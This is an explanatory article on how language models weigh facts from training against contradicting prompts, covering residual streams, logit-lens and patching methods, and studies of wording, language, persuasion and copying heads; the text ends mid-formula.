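# When one language model has several routes to an answer and they disagree

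## How one model can hold several routes to an answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. When it answers a question, it can use both facts learned in training and information in the prompt. These usually support the same answer, but they conflict in the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", where the first sentence supports "London" rather than the correct answer, "Warsaw", learned in training. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, made nearly 63,000 prompts of this form by pairing countries with other countries' capitals. They found that models sometimes give the true capital and sometimes the one in the prompt.

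A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and holds in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The memory answer is the one this knowledge favours, and the context answer is the one the text of the prompt favours. Neither is always right. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. A model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final has learned that Argentina are the world champions. A prompt that reports Spain's victory should override that memory, but a falsehood that an attacker has inserted into the prompt should not.

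A pathway is any route inside the model by which stored information or information in the prompt changes the answer. A circuit is a pathway that researchers have traced to particular components. Recalling a fact and copying a claim from the prompt are the best-studied cases, but a model might also judge whether a statement sounds right. If several pathways in one model favour different answers about the capital of Poland, it is unclear which answer the model as a whole accepts, or whether it accepts any single answer. The design of these models makes such disagreements easy to produce.

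### From text to scores

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, the model computes a logit, a score for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

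Between the text and the logits lies a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, which starts out as a code for the token at that position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the step as

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

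Here $x^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $m^{l}$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention part takes $x^{l-1}$, and the MLP takes $x^{l-1} + a^{l}$. The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

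The attention part of each layer consists of attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve per layer. A head moves information from one token position to another. It computes how much weight to give each position up to the current one and, separately, what information to carry over from it. In the Poland prompt, the model predicts its answer at the last position, after "A:", where neither city appears, so it needs information from earlier positions. One head may give most of its weight to the earlier token "London" and carry that over. Another may give its weight to "Poland" and carry over facts about the country that earlier layers have added at that position.

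An MLP transforms the vector at each position without access to other positions. Researchers often link MLPs to stored facts because experiments have repeatedly found that MLPs are involved when a model retrieves what it has learned about a name.

Some newer models depart from this standard design. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examines models that keep several residual streams in parallel and mix them through learned weights. Most existing tools for looking inside a model assume a single stream, so they do not apply directly to these models.

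### Why two answers can build up at once

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the result of the comparison is that token's logit. Write $u_W$ for the vector that belongs to "Warsaw". Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the comparison, the logit is the product $u_W \cdot x^{L}$, where $L$ is the last layer. Since $x^{L}$ is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

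$$\text{logit}(\text{Warsaw}) = u_W \cdot x^{0} + \sum_{l} u_W \cdot a^{l} + \sum_{l} u_W \cdot m^{l}$$

The same holds for "London", with its own vector. Every head and every MLP therefore contributes positively or negatively to each city, and these contributions need not agree. Yu and colleagues sort attention heads by subtracting each head's contribution to one city from its contribution to the other. The sign of the difference shows which answer the head promotes. Ortu and colleagues do the same for whole attention and MLP blocks, using prompts that first redefine a fact ("iPhone was developed by Google") and then ask the model to complete it.

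An example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose that the pathways from parametric knowledge add 3 to the logit of "Warsaw", that the pathways from the prompt add 4 to the logit of "London", and that everything else in the model adds equally to both. In a choice between these two tokens alone, the probability of "Warsaw" is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{4}} = \frac{1}{1+e} \approx 0.27$$

If the question is reworded to weaken copying, so that the prompt adds only 2 to "London", the probability of "Warsaw" becomes $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{2})$, or about 73%. A program that always takes the more likely token prints "London" for the original wording and "Warsaw" for the new one, although memory contributed 3 both times. Someone who saw only the printed words might conclude that the model had forgotten the capital of Poland and then remembered it. Real models do change their answers with the wording,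 sometimes drastically. If the program instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, as is common, even the original wording yields "Warsaw" about one time in four.

Probabilities are also a poor measure of how much a component does. In the invented example, one more head that adds 1 point to "Warsaw" would raise its probability from 27% to 50% under the original wording. If the prompt had pushed "London" by 9 instead of 4, the same head would have raised "Warsaw" from about 0.2% to 0.7%, and an experimenter looking at percentages would probably have dismissed it. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the difference between two logits as the main measure. They say a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started.

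Although the outputs add up, each later output depends on the earlier ones. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that when someone adds a vector to the stream halfway up, every layer above receives a changed input and responds non-linearly, so the final state does not simply shift by that vector. In the Poland example, removing the heads that contribute 4 to "London" might not lower its logit by 4. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little in a normal run but take over when an experimenter disables the heads that usually do the job. In one study, the backup heads made up for roughly 70% of the lost effect. "Memory adds 3" therefore describes only one run of the model on one prompt.

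### Four methods for looking inside

The logit lens decodes an intermediate layer's residual stream as if it were the last layer's, which gives a ranking of candidate answers partway through the computation. The method is rough, and Ortu and colleagues warn that it can misrepresent what matters, especially in early layers.

Ablation switches a component off to see what changes. The experimenter overwrites its output with zeros, or with its average output over many prompts.

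Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If patching one component from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Ablation is less precise, because switching the component off also disturbs anything else it might handle, such as the sentence's language or grammar.

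Steering strengthens or weakens an internal signal while the model runs. For example, Yu and colleagues multiply the signal from a single attention head by a chosen factor. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the signal, and a negative factor reverses it.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additive design does not justify the logit lens or steering, because the layers in between are not linear, and that each method should be judged by its results. That seems right, and it means that a reading from the logit lens needs support from an intervention before it counts as evidence about causes.

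### Three kinds of conflict

The Poland prompt is an example of context-memory conflict, in which the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. The term comes from *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) that classifies conflicts by where the conflicting information comes from. They attribute context-memory conflict to two main causes. Either the world has changed since training, in which case the prompt is likely to be right, or the prompt contains misinformation and is wrong. A method that makes a model always follow the prompt, or always ignore it, will fail in one of these cases.

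Two parts of the context can also contradict each other, which the survey calls inter-context conflict. This happens when a search tool returns an old document and a new one, or a genuine page and a fake one. Several studies in the survey found that models tend to follow the document that matches their parametric knowledge.

In intra-memory conflict, the conflicting information is all stored in the model's weights. Training texts contradict one another, so a model may learn more than one version of a fact. Knowledge editing, in which engineers alter a few weights to change a single fact, can leave the old version retrievable under some wordings. Xu and colleagues identify intra-memory conflict by whether a model gives different answers to questions that mean the same thing. But they also list random sampling among its causes, which makes differing answers ambiguous evidence. As the invented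 example showed, a model with fixed contributions of 3 and 4 will give both answers if it runs often enough. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) defines intra-memory conflict as inconsistent information about the same subject in the weights. That definition is closer to what most people want to know, but it is much harder to check.

Researchers still use the threefold division. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, applies it to AI agents whose saved memories contradict their written instructions for a task. The memories and the instructions both reach the model as text in the prompt, so this is an inter-context conflict, even though one side is called memory.

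Researchers usually create these conflicts artificially, so their experiments don't show how often conflicts occur outside the laboratory. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that such conflicts were rare in the real web evidence her group collected for checking claims, and that artificial test sets had exaggerated the conflicts' effect.

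### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who discuss this subject often conflate four claims: a model contains several routes to an answer, these routes sometimes disagree, they draw on separate stores of knowledge, and the model therefore has no single set of beliefs.

A model can have several routes that support the same answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four mechanisms. Some attention heads draw on the word "Colosseum" and promote related words, including "Rome" and "Italy". Other heads draw on "country" and promote many countries, whatever the landmark. A third group of heads does both, and the MLPs also promote countries in general. Most of these mechanisms cannot produce the answer alone, but they all promote "Italy",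 so their combined output gives the right answer.

Two pathways disagree only when they favour incompatible answers to the same question. In the same experiments, one head still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". That would be a bad completion, but it contradicts nothing, since Jordan did play basketball. A model that prints "London" does not establish a disagreement either, because it may have had no memory answer to override. Fouilhé and colleagues checked for this by also asking for each fact without the contradicting sentence. Some smaller models that had seemed to follow the prompt over memory about who wrote a book turned out to recall none of the authors in the test.

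The disagreeing pathways in the Poland prompt clearly draw on separate stores, since one side comes from the weights and the other from the text. When both pathways are within the weights, it is hard to tell whether their stores are separate. Two wordings might reach two stored versions of a fact, or they might reach one stored association with different strength. The natural test is to change one version and see whether the other survives. Pham and colleagues, who trained models on contradictory biographies, suggest that distinct circuits may encode the competing facts. Researchers may also not know where to look. Augenstein reports an experiment in which removing most of the MLP neurons under study barely changed the predictions, which conflicts with the common view that those neurons hold most of the knowledge.

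The claim about beliefs is different because measuring components can't settle it without some account of what a belief is. One could treat the sum as the belief and read the 27% for "Warsaw" as a degree of confidence, since a person who weighs conflicting testimony also reaches one verdict from many influences. But the figure jumped to 73% when only the wording changed, and wording has no bearing on where Poland's government sits. One could instead attribute a separate belief to each pathway, or say that the model holds inconsistent beliefs and uses them in different situations, as some philosophers say people do. Choosing between these readings would require knowing at least whether the model's answers stay the same across rewordings, and whether it relies on the same answer when it reasons or acts.

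## Asking the same question in different ways

The easiest way to study competing answers is to change the prompt and read the model's output. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works on commercial systems too. But the output shows only which answer the model gave, and quite different internal mechanisms could produce the same answer.

Yu and colleagues ran the Poland prompt on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the models gave the memory answer more often for countries that were common in the training text. But they tested only one wording and one kind of fact. In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models, adding larger Pythia models and two recent families, Qwen3 from Alibaba and Ministral-3 from Mistral. They used 47,299 prompts on the capitals of 218 countries and about 1,900 more on five other relations: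 an athlete's sport, a book's author, a company's founder, a company's headquarters and a country's official language.

### One contradicted fact, 31 models

Larger models gave the memory answer more often. Across all models and relations, the rank correlation between parameter count and the share of memory answers was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the share rises with every increase in size.

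Part of this link probably arises because larger models recall more facts. Without the contradicting sentence, the smallest Pythia recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, and the correlation with size was weakest on those two relations (0.48 and 0.43, against 0.77 to 0.81 on the other four). A model can't answer from memory if it can't recall the fact, so these two relations give a fairer estimate of how size affects whether a model follows its memory or the contradicting sentence. Frequency also had a less consistent effect than Yu and colleagues had found. In 17 of the 31 models, the memory answer was clearly favoured for common countries, but in the largest, Qwen3-32B, frequency made almost no difference.

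Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions or reason at length. This post-training lowered the share of memory answers by 12.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3. Some individual changes were much larger. For questions about book authors, the share fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 of the same size. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the bare text of the prompt, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply, and in the main test they read only the first ten tokens of the answer. This kept the comparison equal, but it is an unusual setup for post-trained models and left the reasoning versions no room to reason.

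All 31 models gave the context answer more often when the single false sentence was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens arguing for the same false claim. The increase was 19 points for the median model and 57 for the most affected.

Irrelevant text can also make a model more likely to give the context answer, so the effect of a detailed account is hard to attribute to the model weighing evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence about Poland and the question, the share of context answers from Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. The share was only 41% when the filler came first and the false sentence stood right before the question, which is the reverse of what one would expect if the model simply copied the most recent text. In other families the same paragraph often lowered context answers, by up to 28.2 points in Qwen3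 and 38.8 in Ministral-3, although it raised them in a few models from both families.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer in 0.0% of prompts that ended in the original form, "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The rate rose to 71% with the ending "The capital of Poland is" and to 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". (The paper's abstract gives 80 points as the maximum effect of wording, apparently from a smaller test on Pythia alone.) The rate for the GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points, so the problem persists in newer models. Anyone who tested Qwen3-14B with only the original wording would have concluded that it always follows the prompt.

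### What a changed answer can mean

These results are consistent with a model that stores "Warsaw" in one pathway and copies "London" through another, with the wording changing how much each contributes to the answer. They might also fit a model with a single store of facts that it reads unreliably, so that small changes in the prompt sometimes make it retrieve the wrong one. Or the model may be treating the first sentence as an assumption it should accept. A student who reads "The capital of Poland is London" at the start of an exam question may well answer "London" while still knowing that the capital is Warsaw.

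One way to test for stipulation is to deny the false claim instead of asserting it. After "The capital of Poland is not London", a cooperative reader has no reason to answer "London", but a pathway that copies any city in the prompt would still promote it. Fouilhé and colleagues tried this on the Pythia models, recording whether each model scored the named city above the true capital. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, did so in 96% of prompts with the assertion and 97% with the denial. In the largest, with 12 billion, the denial cut the figure from 51% to 9%. The small model's answers look like plain copying, while the large model's depend on whether the claim is asserted or denied. Copying can return in larger models, though. When the plant-cell paragraph came between the denial and the question, Pythia-2.8B scored the denied city higher in 64% of prompts, up from 9% without the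 paragraph, even though nothing in those prompts suggested that the city was the capital.

Another check compares facts that change with facts that don't. A sensible reader should accept a correction about this year's champions more readily than one about something fixed. Augenstein reports that her group gave models altered contexts for both kinds of fact, and for matters of dispute. The models accepted the altered contexts more readily for facts that never change, which is hard to reconcile with sensible updating.

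Follow-up questions can show whether a model relies on a claim or merely repeats it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They inserted a belief of the period into the model's reply, for instance that an invisible aether transmits light, and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. After training on 300 sample answers per character, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it defended the period belief in only 14% of challenges and reasoned from it in 35% of the questions that depended on it. A more intensive method, which also trained the model to describe itself as the character, raised these figures to 62% and 70%.

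The same procedure would work for the Poland prompt. After the model has answered "London", an experimenter could ask which airport is nearest to the Polish parliament. This is probably a better test than challenging the answer, because models also abandon true answers when someone pushes back, so abandoning "London" would not show that the model was only playing along.

### Producing an answer and judging one

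Models often do better on questions like "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on questions like "What is the capital of France?", even though both seem to test the same knowledge. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time. When they gave it a score to judge, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

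The paper applies this to two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about a score when Alice is right. The model accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's with probability 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%. It accepts both scores about 10% of the time, neither about 18% and only Bob's about 2%. The calculation treats the two judgements as independent, which they may not be. Letting the model reason for longer did not close the gap between producing answers and judging them.

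To see where the gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to judge whether a fact was true before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated material damaged production much more than judgement. When the researchers then changed the answers in the training text, the models switched to producing the new answer, but they accepted both the new and the old when asked about each in turn. Commercial models showed a weaker version of this with weekly pop charts. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same rank a week earlier or later.

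A single store could explain these results, so they don't show that production and judgement draw on different stores. Suppose a model gives 40% probability to the right score of a game and spreads the rest evenly over a hundred wrong ones. When asked to produce a score, it is right 40% of the time. It can still easily reject any particular wrong score, because each has a probability of only 0.6%. One store can also hold both an old and a new answer. The model then produces whichever is more probable, but accepts any answer whose probability is far enough above that of the wrong ones.

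If a model uses a single list to produce and judge answers, it should rank the candidates in the same order in both tasks. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores a model gives when producing answers with those it gives when judging them, across the whole set of candidates. The two sets of scores often failed to match in question answering, word-meaning tasks and next-word prediction. A lenient threshold cannot explain the mismatch, because it does not change the order. Noise in either set of scores could, so the mismatch is evidence against a single store that is read cleanly, but it does not establish that there are two stores. Testing whether production and judgement run through different circuits requires methods that examine the model's internals.

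The form of the judgement matters too. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, includes a small experiment in which reasoning models chose between their own earlier wrong answer and the true one. All of them were able to reject their own answer. But a choice between two options is an easy kind of judgement. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that, on the same exam questions, picking from a list is much easier than answering without options, while judging one option at a time as true or false is nearly as hard. Some of the reported gap between producing and judging answers may therefore come from showing the model the alternatives.

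In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested models without needing a correct answer. They asked each of ten leading models to produce something with a given property, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. The tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for single examples of a concept and 0.60 for lists of examples. Google's Gemini 2.5, for example, listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that the line had all of them. When the researchers reran 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the test's most common verdict. Most of these disagreements are therefore too stable to be the result of random sampling.

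Models that agreed with themselves more also tended to repeat more of the physician-confirmed medical mistakes in Mancoridis and Hitzig's set, even after adjusting for scores on medical exams. The comparison rests on ten models, and the link does not appear within any single model. The link also weakens considerably without one test, which measures whether a model endorses an answer that it has itself supported with incomplete reasoning. A model that approves of whatever it reads would do well on that test, so some of the measured consistency may be just a tendency to approve.

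### The same fact in different languages

If a model stores each fact once for all languages, translating a question should not change the answer. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six models 898 factual questions in ten languages, with no supporting text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.9% correctly in English and 40.1% in Chinese. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, answered 43.5% correctly in English and 15.4% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues take such gaps to mean that a model's memories depend on the language of the question.

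In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025), Piratla, Jain and colleagues disagree, and they devised a test to separate the two accounts. One of their questions is when Kreeda Bharti was established. The answer, 1992, comes from an article that exists only in the Hindi Wikipedia. If the model couldn't reach the fact in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers would be guesses with no reason to centre on 1992. If it can reach the fact but with less certainty, its answers should scatter around that year.

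They describe the second case with a list of scores $z$ for the possible answers and a multiplier for each language:

$$p_{\text{source}} = \text{softmax}(\alpha_s z), \qquad p_{\text{target}} = \text{softmax}(\alpha_t z)$$

The source language is the one in which the fact appears in the training text, and $\alpha_t$ is smaller than $\alpha_s$. A smaller multiplier flattens the probabilities but keeps the same answer most likely. Suppose two candidates' scores differ by 2 in Hindi, which gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 88%. Halving the multiplier for Hebrew lowers that to 73%, so single answers in the two languages will often differ. But a majority vote over eleven Hebrew answers would pick the same candidate about 95% of the time. If a different candidate were most likely in Hebrew, voting would make the two languages disagree more often.

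Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers to every question from each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As they pooled more answers, the results in different languages became more similar. They estimate that the languages share a top answer for about 90% of questions in one test and 95% in the other. This is good evidence against separate stores with different contents, but it does not rule out separate stores that happen to hold the same fact. The remaining 5–10% of questions may include real conflicts as well as errors in the test questions.

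Their method also shows that a common shortcut, turning off random sampling so that the model always gives the same answer, can mislead researchers. With sampling off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 1986 for Kreeda Bharti every time, but with normal sampling its answers averaged 1991.7. Someone who had seen only the first result would have concluded that the model firmly held a false belief.

The same reasoning applies to the Poland prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues always took the answer with the higher score, so a new wording that only flattened the scores would not have changed the answer. In Qwen3-14B, the answer changed for nearly every country. Loss of certainty, which accounts for most of the differences between languages, therefore cannot account for the effect of wording. The wording must change which of the two cities scores higher, either by shifting the balance between pathways or by systematically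 changing what the model retrieves from a single store. We cannot tell which of these happens from the outputs alone.

Some failures across languages seem to happen before the model tries to recall a fact. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), which covers 17 languages, reports that adding the subject's English name to a question improves both recall and agreement between languages. The model apparently had the fact but failed to connect the foreign name with it.

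Agreement between languages is a poor target because a model can give the same wrong answer in both. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore counts only the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it still gets right in translation. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in twelve languages and found that the method with the highest accuracy on familiar kinds of question did not make answers the most consistent.

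### Longer conversations

Each turn of a conversation is added to the prompt for the next, so a model that is asked the same question again answers it with more text in its context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, had them debate or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts from the other side. The actions the models chose also shifted, though not always by the same amount.

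These are large shifts, but they concern values and policy, where a good argument may justify changing an answer. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates three failures that a simple count of changes doesn't distinguish: dropping a belief for no reason, keeping one despite relevant new information, and changing one because of irrelevant text. The plant-cell paragraph is clearly irrelevant text, but a debate about a moral dilemma is harder to classify.

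The length of the conversation may also matter less than the figures suggest. When Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated positions shifted early and then levelled off, while choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew. The early shift in stated positions looks more like the effect of the Poland prompt, where one sentence is enough, than like slow erosion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, also tested models in persuasive conversations and found that measures meant to make the models more resistant had substantial limits, which varied from model to model.

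In another ACL paper, *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested plain facts. They selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One correct answer was Marcelo Viana, the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When the researchers added misleading context, such as a report that six other AI agents had answered "Jacob Palis", accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Because the model had been right 30 times out of 30, unreliable stored knowledge is a poor explanation for the drop. Deference is a better one, since people also give way to a unanimous group.

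To predict which facts would hold, Xu, Zhao and colleagues asked about eight related facts for each question on average, for example about the rest of Viana's career. They combined the results into one score,

$$S = p_0 \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

where $p_0$ is the share of correct answers to the main question and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the shares for the $m$ related ones. Under milder pressure than in the first test, the Qwen3 model lost 17.6 points of accuracy on the third of facts with the best-known surroundings and 28.8 on the third with the worst. When the researchers asked it to reconsider its answer, the losses shrank to 9.6 and 16.0 points. In many cases, then, the misleading text had changed the answer without removing the model's access to the fact.

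When a question is repeated within one conversation, the earlier answers are in the prompt and can influence the later ones. *From Drift to Coherence*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, describes probabilities that wander and then settle as a model answers the same question repeatedly. Ten answers from separate conversations, as in the language experiments, are therefore better evidence about what is in the weights than ten answers in a row from one conversation.

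A model may also change its answer to a question with one right answer simply because it solved the problem better or worse the second time. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, also at ACL, 2026) avoids this by using multiple-choice questions to which every option is correct, and measures only whether the model keeps to its choice as the text grows. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but those models also made more logical errors, so keeping to an answer and reasoning correctly from it appear to be separate skills.

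## Reading the model's answer before its last layer

A model's output shows only the final balance between its pathways, but researchers can also decode the top answer from the residual stream at an earlier layer. Given the Poland prompt, the top answer might be "Warsaw" at layer 14 and "London" at the last layer. This is called early-exit disagreement, named after early exit, a way of saving computation in which a network outputs its answer from an intermediate layer and skips the rest.

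Several researchers say such a model knew the truth and then overrode it. Whether that is fair depends on what a reading from an intermediate layer measures.

### Networks that could have stopped earlier

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, studied early exit in networks that classify images. They attached six small classifiers to each network, at points where it had done between 15% and 90% of its computation, and trained each one to name the object from the network's state at that point. They counted the network as "overthinking" an image if any of the six was right, since it could have stopped there, and found this for up to 95% of images. When they let the network stop as soon as an internal classifier was confident enough, average computation fell by more than half on two of the three sets of images and by more than a quarter on the third.

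The extra layers sometimes did harm. In up to half of a network's errors, an internal classifier had given the right label before the last layer gave a wrong one. That figure probably overstates how often the network had already reached the right answer, because one of six classifiers may be right by luck on a hard image. The classifiers were also trained on the correct labels, so they may pick up information that the rest of the network never uses. Disagreement among them was still a useful warning, because it was much higher on images that the network got wrong.

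### Forty wrong examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Overthinking the Truth*, testing 11 models on 14 classification datasets with subjects ranging from financial news to hate speech. Their prompts contain a series of worked examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new, unlabelled case. In the misleading version, every label is wrong in a consistent way, so all the positive reviews are labelled "negative" and all the negative ones "positive".

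GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was right 28 percentage points less often after 40 wrong examples than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it became roughly twice as likely to choose the label that fitted the false pattern as the examples accumulated, so its errors were not random, as they would have been from confusion alone.

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. From a certain depth, which they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising after correct examples but fell after wrong ones. In GPT-J, this divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It began between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B and at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B.

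Stopping early therefore helped, though by very different amounts. The table gives average accuracy across the datasets for three models.

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, early exit | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

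The gain for GPT-NeoX is smaller than its margin of error, so GPT-J, which Halawi and colleagues examined most closely, is also a favourable case.

To find the cause, they switched off GPT-J's late attention heads and its late MLPs separately. Without the late heads, accuracy after wrong examples was 47.6%, almost the same as with early exit. Without the late MLPs it was 38.0%, hardly better than the full model. This suggested that some late heads were copying labels from the examples. In one toy prompt, the examples label vegetables as "sport" and the new case is "beet". A copying head would attend to the labels that follow "tomato" and "garlic", because those are also vegetables, and promote "sport". The researchers scored each head $h$ by how closely it fits the first half of this description:

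$$\text{PM}^{h} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} \text{Att}^{h}(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} \text{Att}^{h}(x, y_i)$$

Here $\text{Att}^{h}(x, y_i)$ is the head's attention from the new case $x$ to the label $y_i$ of an earlier example, and $n$ is the number of possible labels. High scores first appeared around the critical layers. Halawi and colleagues call the high-scoring heads false induction heads, after induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text.

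Switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed on average 38.9% of the gap between accuracy after correct examples and accuracy after wrong ones. Accuracy after correct examples barely changed, and switching off five random heads had little effect. On average, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random heads, the difference was about zero. The researchers had chosen the five heads using only the toy dataset, so the heads' role carries over to real tasks. About three-fifths of the gap remained, either because other components also copy or because setting a head's output to zero disturbs the rest of the model.

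This is good evidence that GPT-J copies false labels late in its computation, but weaker evidence that the earlier layers hold the correct answer. Even with early exit, GPT-J was wrong in more than half of the cases that followed wrong examples. The accuracy measure is also relative. On a task with two labels, an answer counts as right if the correct label gets a higher probability than it typically gets on that dataset. This corrects for a general preference for one label, but a reading can then count as "positive" even when the layer gives "negative" a higher probability.

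The late layers may not be making a mistake, either. As with the Poland prompt, the model may be accepting the prompt's premise, here that the two words have swapped meanings. Halawi and colleagues tested whether the models were just learning new names for the classes by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset of film reviews. The early layers then did no better than chance. Their advantage therefore depends on the ordinary meaning of the labels, as expected if it comes from parametric knowledge. But a model can have that knowledge and still be right to follow the pattern in the prompt.

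### Why an early reading can mislead

The logit lens depends on a shortcut. The last layer's state is the intermediate state plus everything that the remaining layers add:

$$x^{L} = x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \left(a^{k} + m^{k}\right)$$

The lens sets the sum on the right to zero. This can distort the reading, because the later layers' contributions often don't average out to zero over many prompts. Suppose the layers after the 14th add 2 points to "London" on every prompt because it is a common word. A reading at layer 14 lacks those points, so it always underrates "London", and the later rise looks like a change of answer even when the prompt has nothing to do with capitals.

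Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured this bias by averaging the lens's predictions over a large body of text and comparing them with the model's own average predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits, a unit of distance between sets of probabilities. By comparison, the average predictions of a very small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens also fails on some models. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the last token the model had read.

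Layers also don't all represent information in the same way. A direction in the residual stream that stands for "Warsaw" at the last layer may stand for something else, or nothing, at layer 5. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. The format of the early layers differs most from the one the lens is designed to read, so the lens is least reliable there.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects the state before decoding it:

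$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x^{l}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l\,x^{l} + b_l)$$

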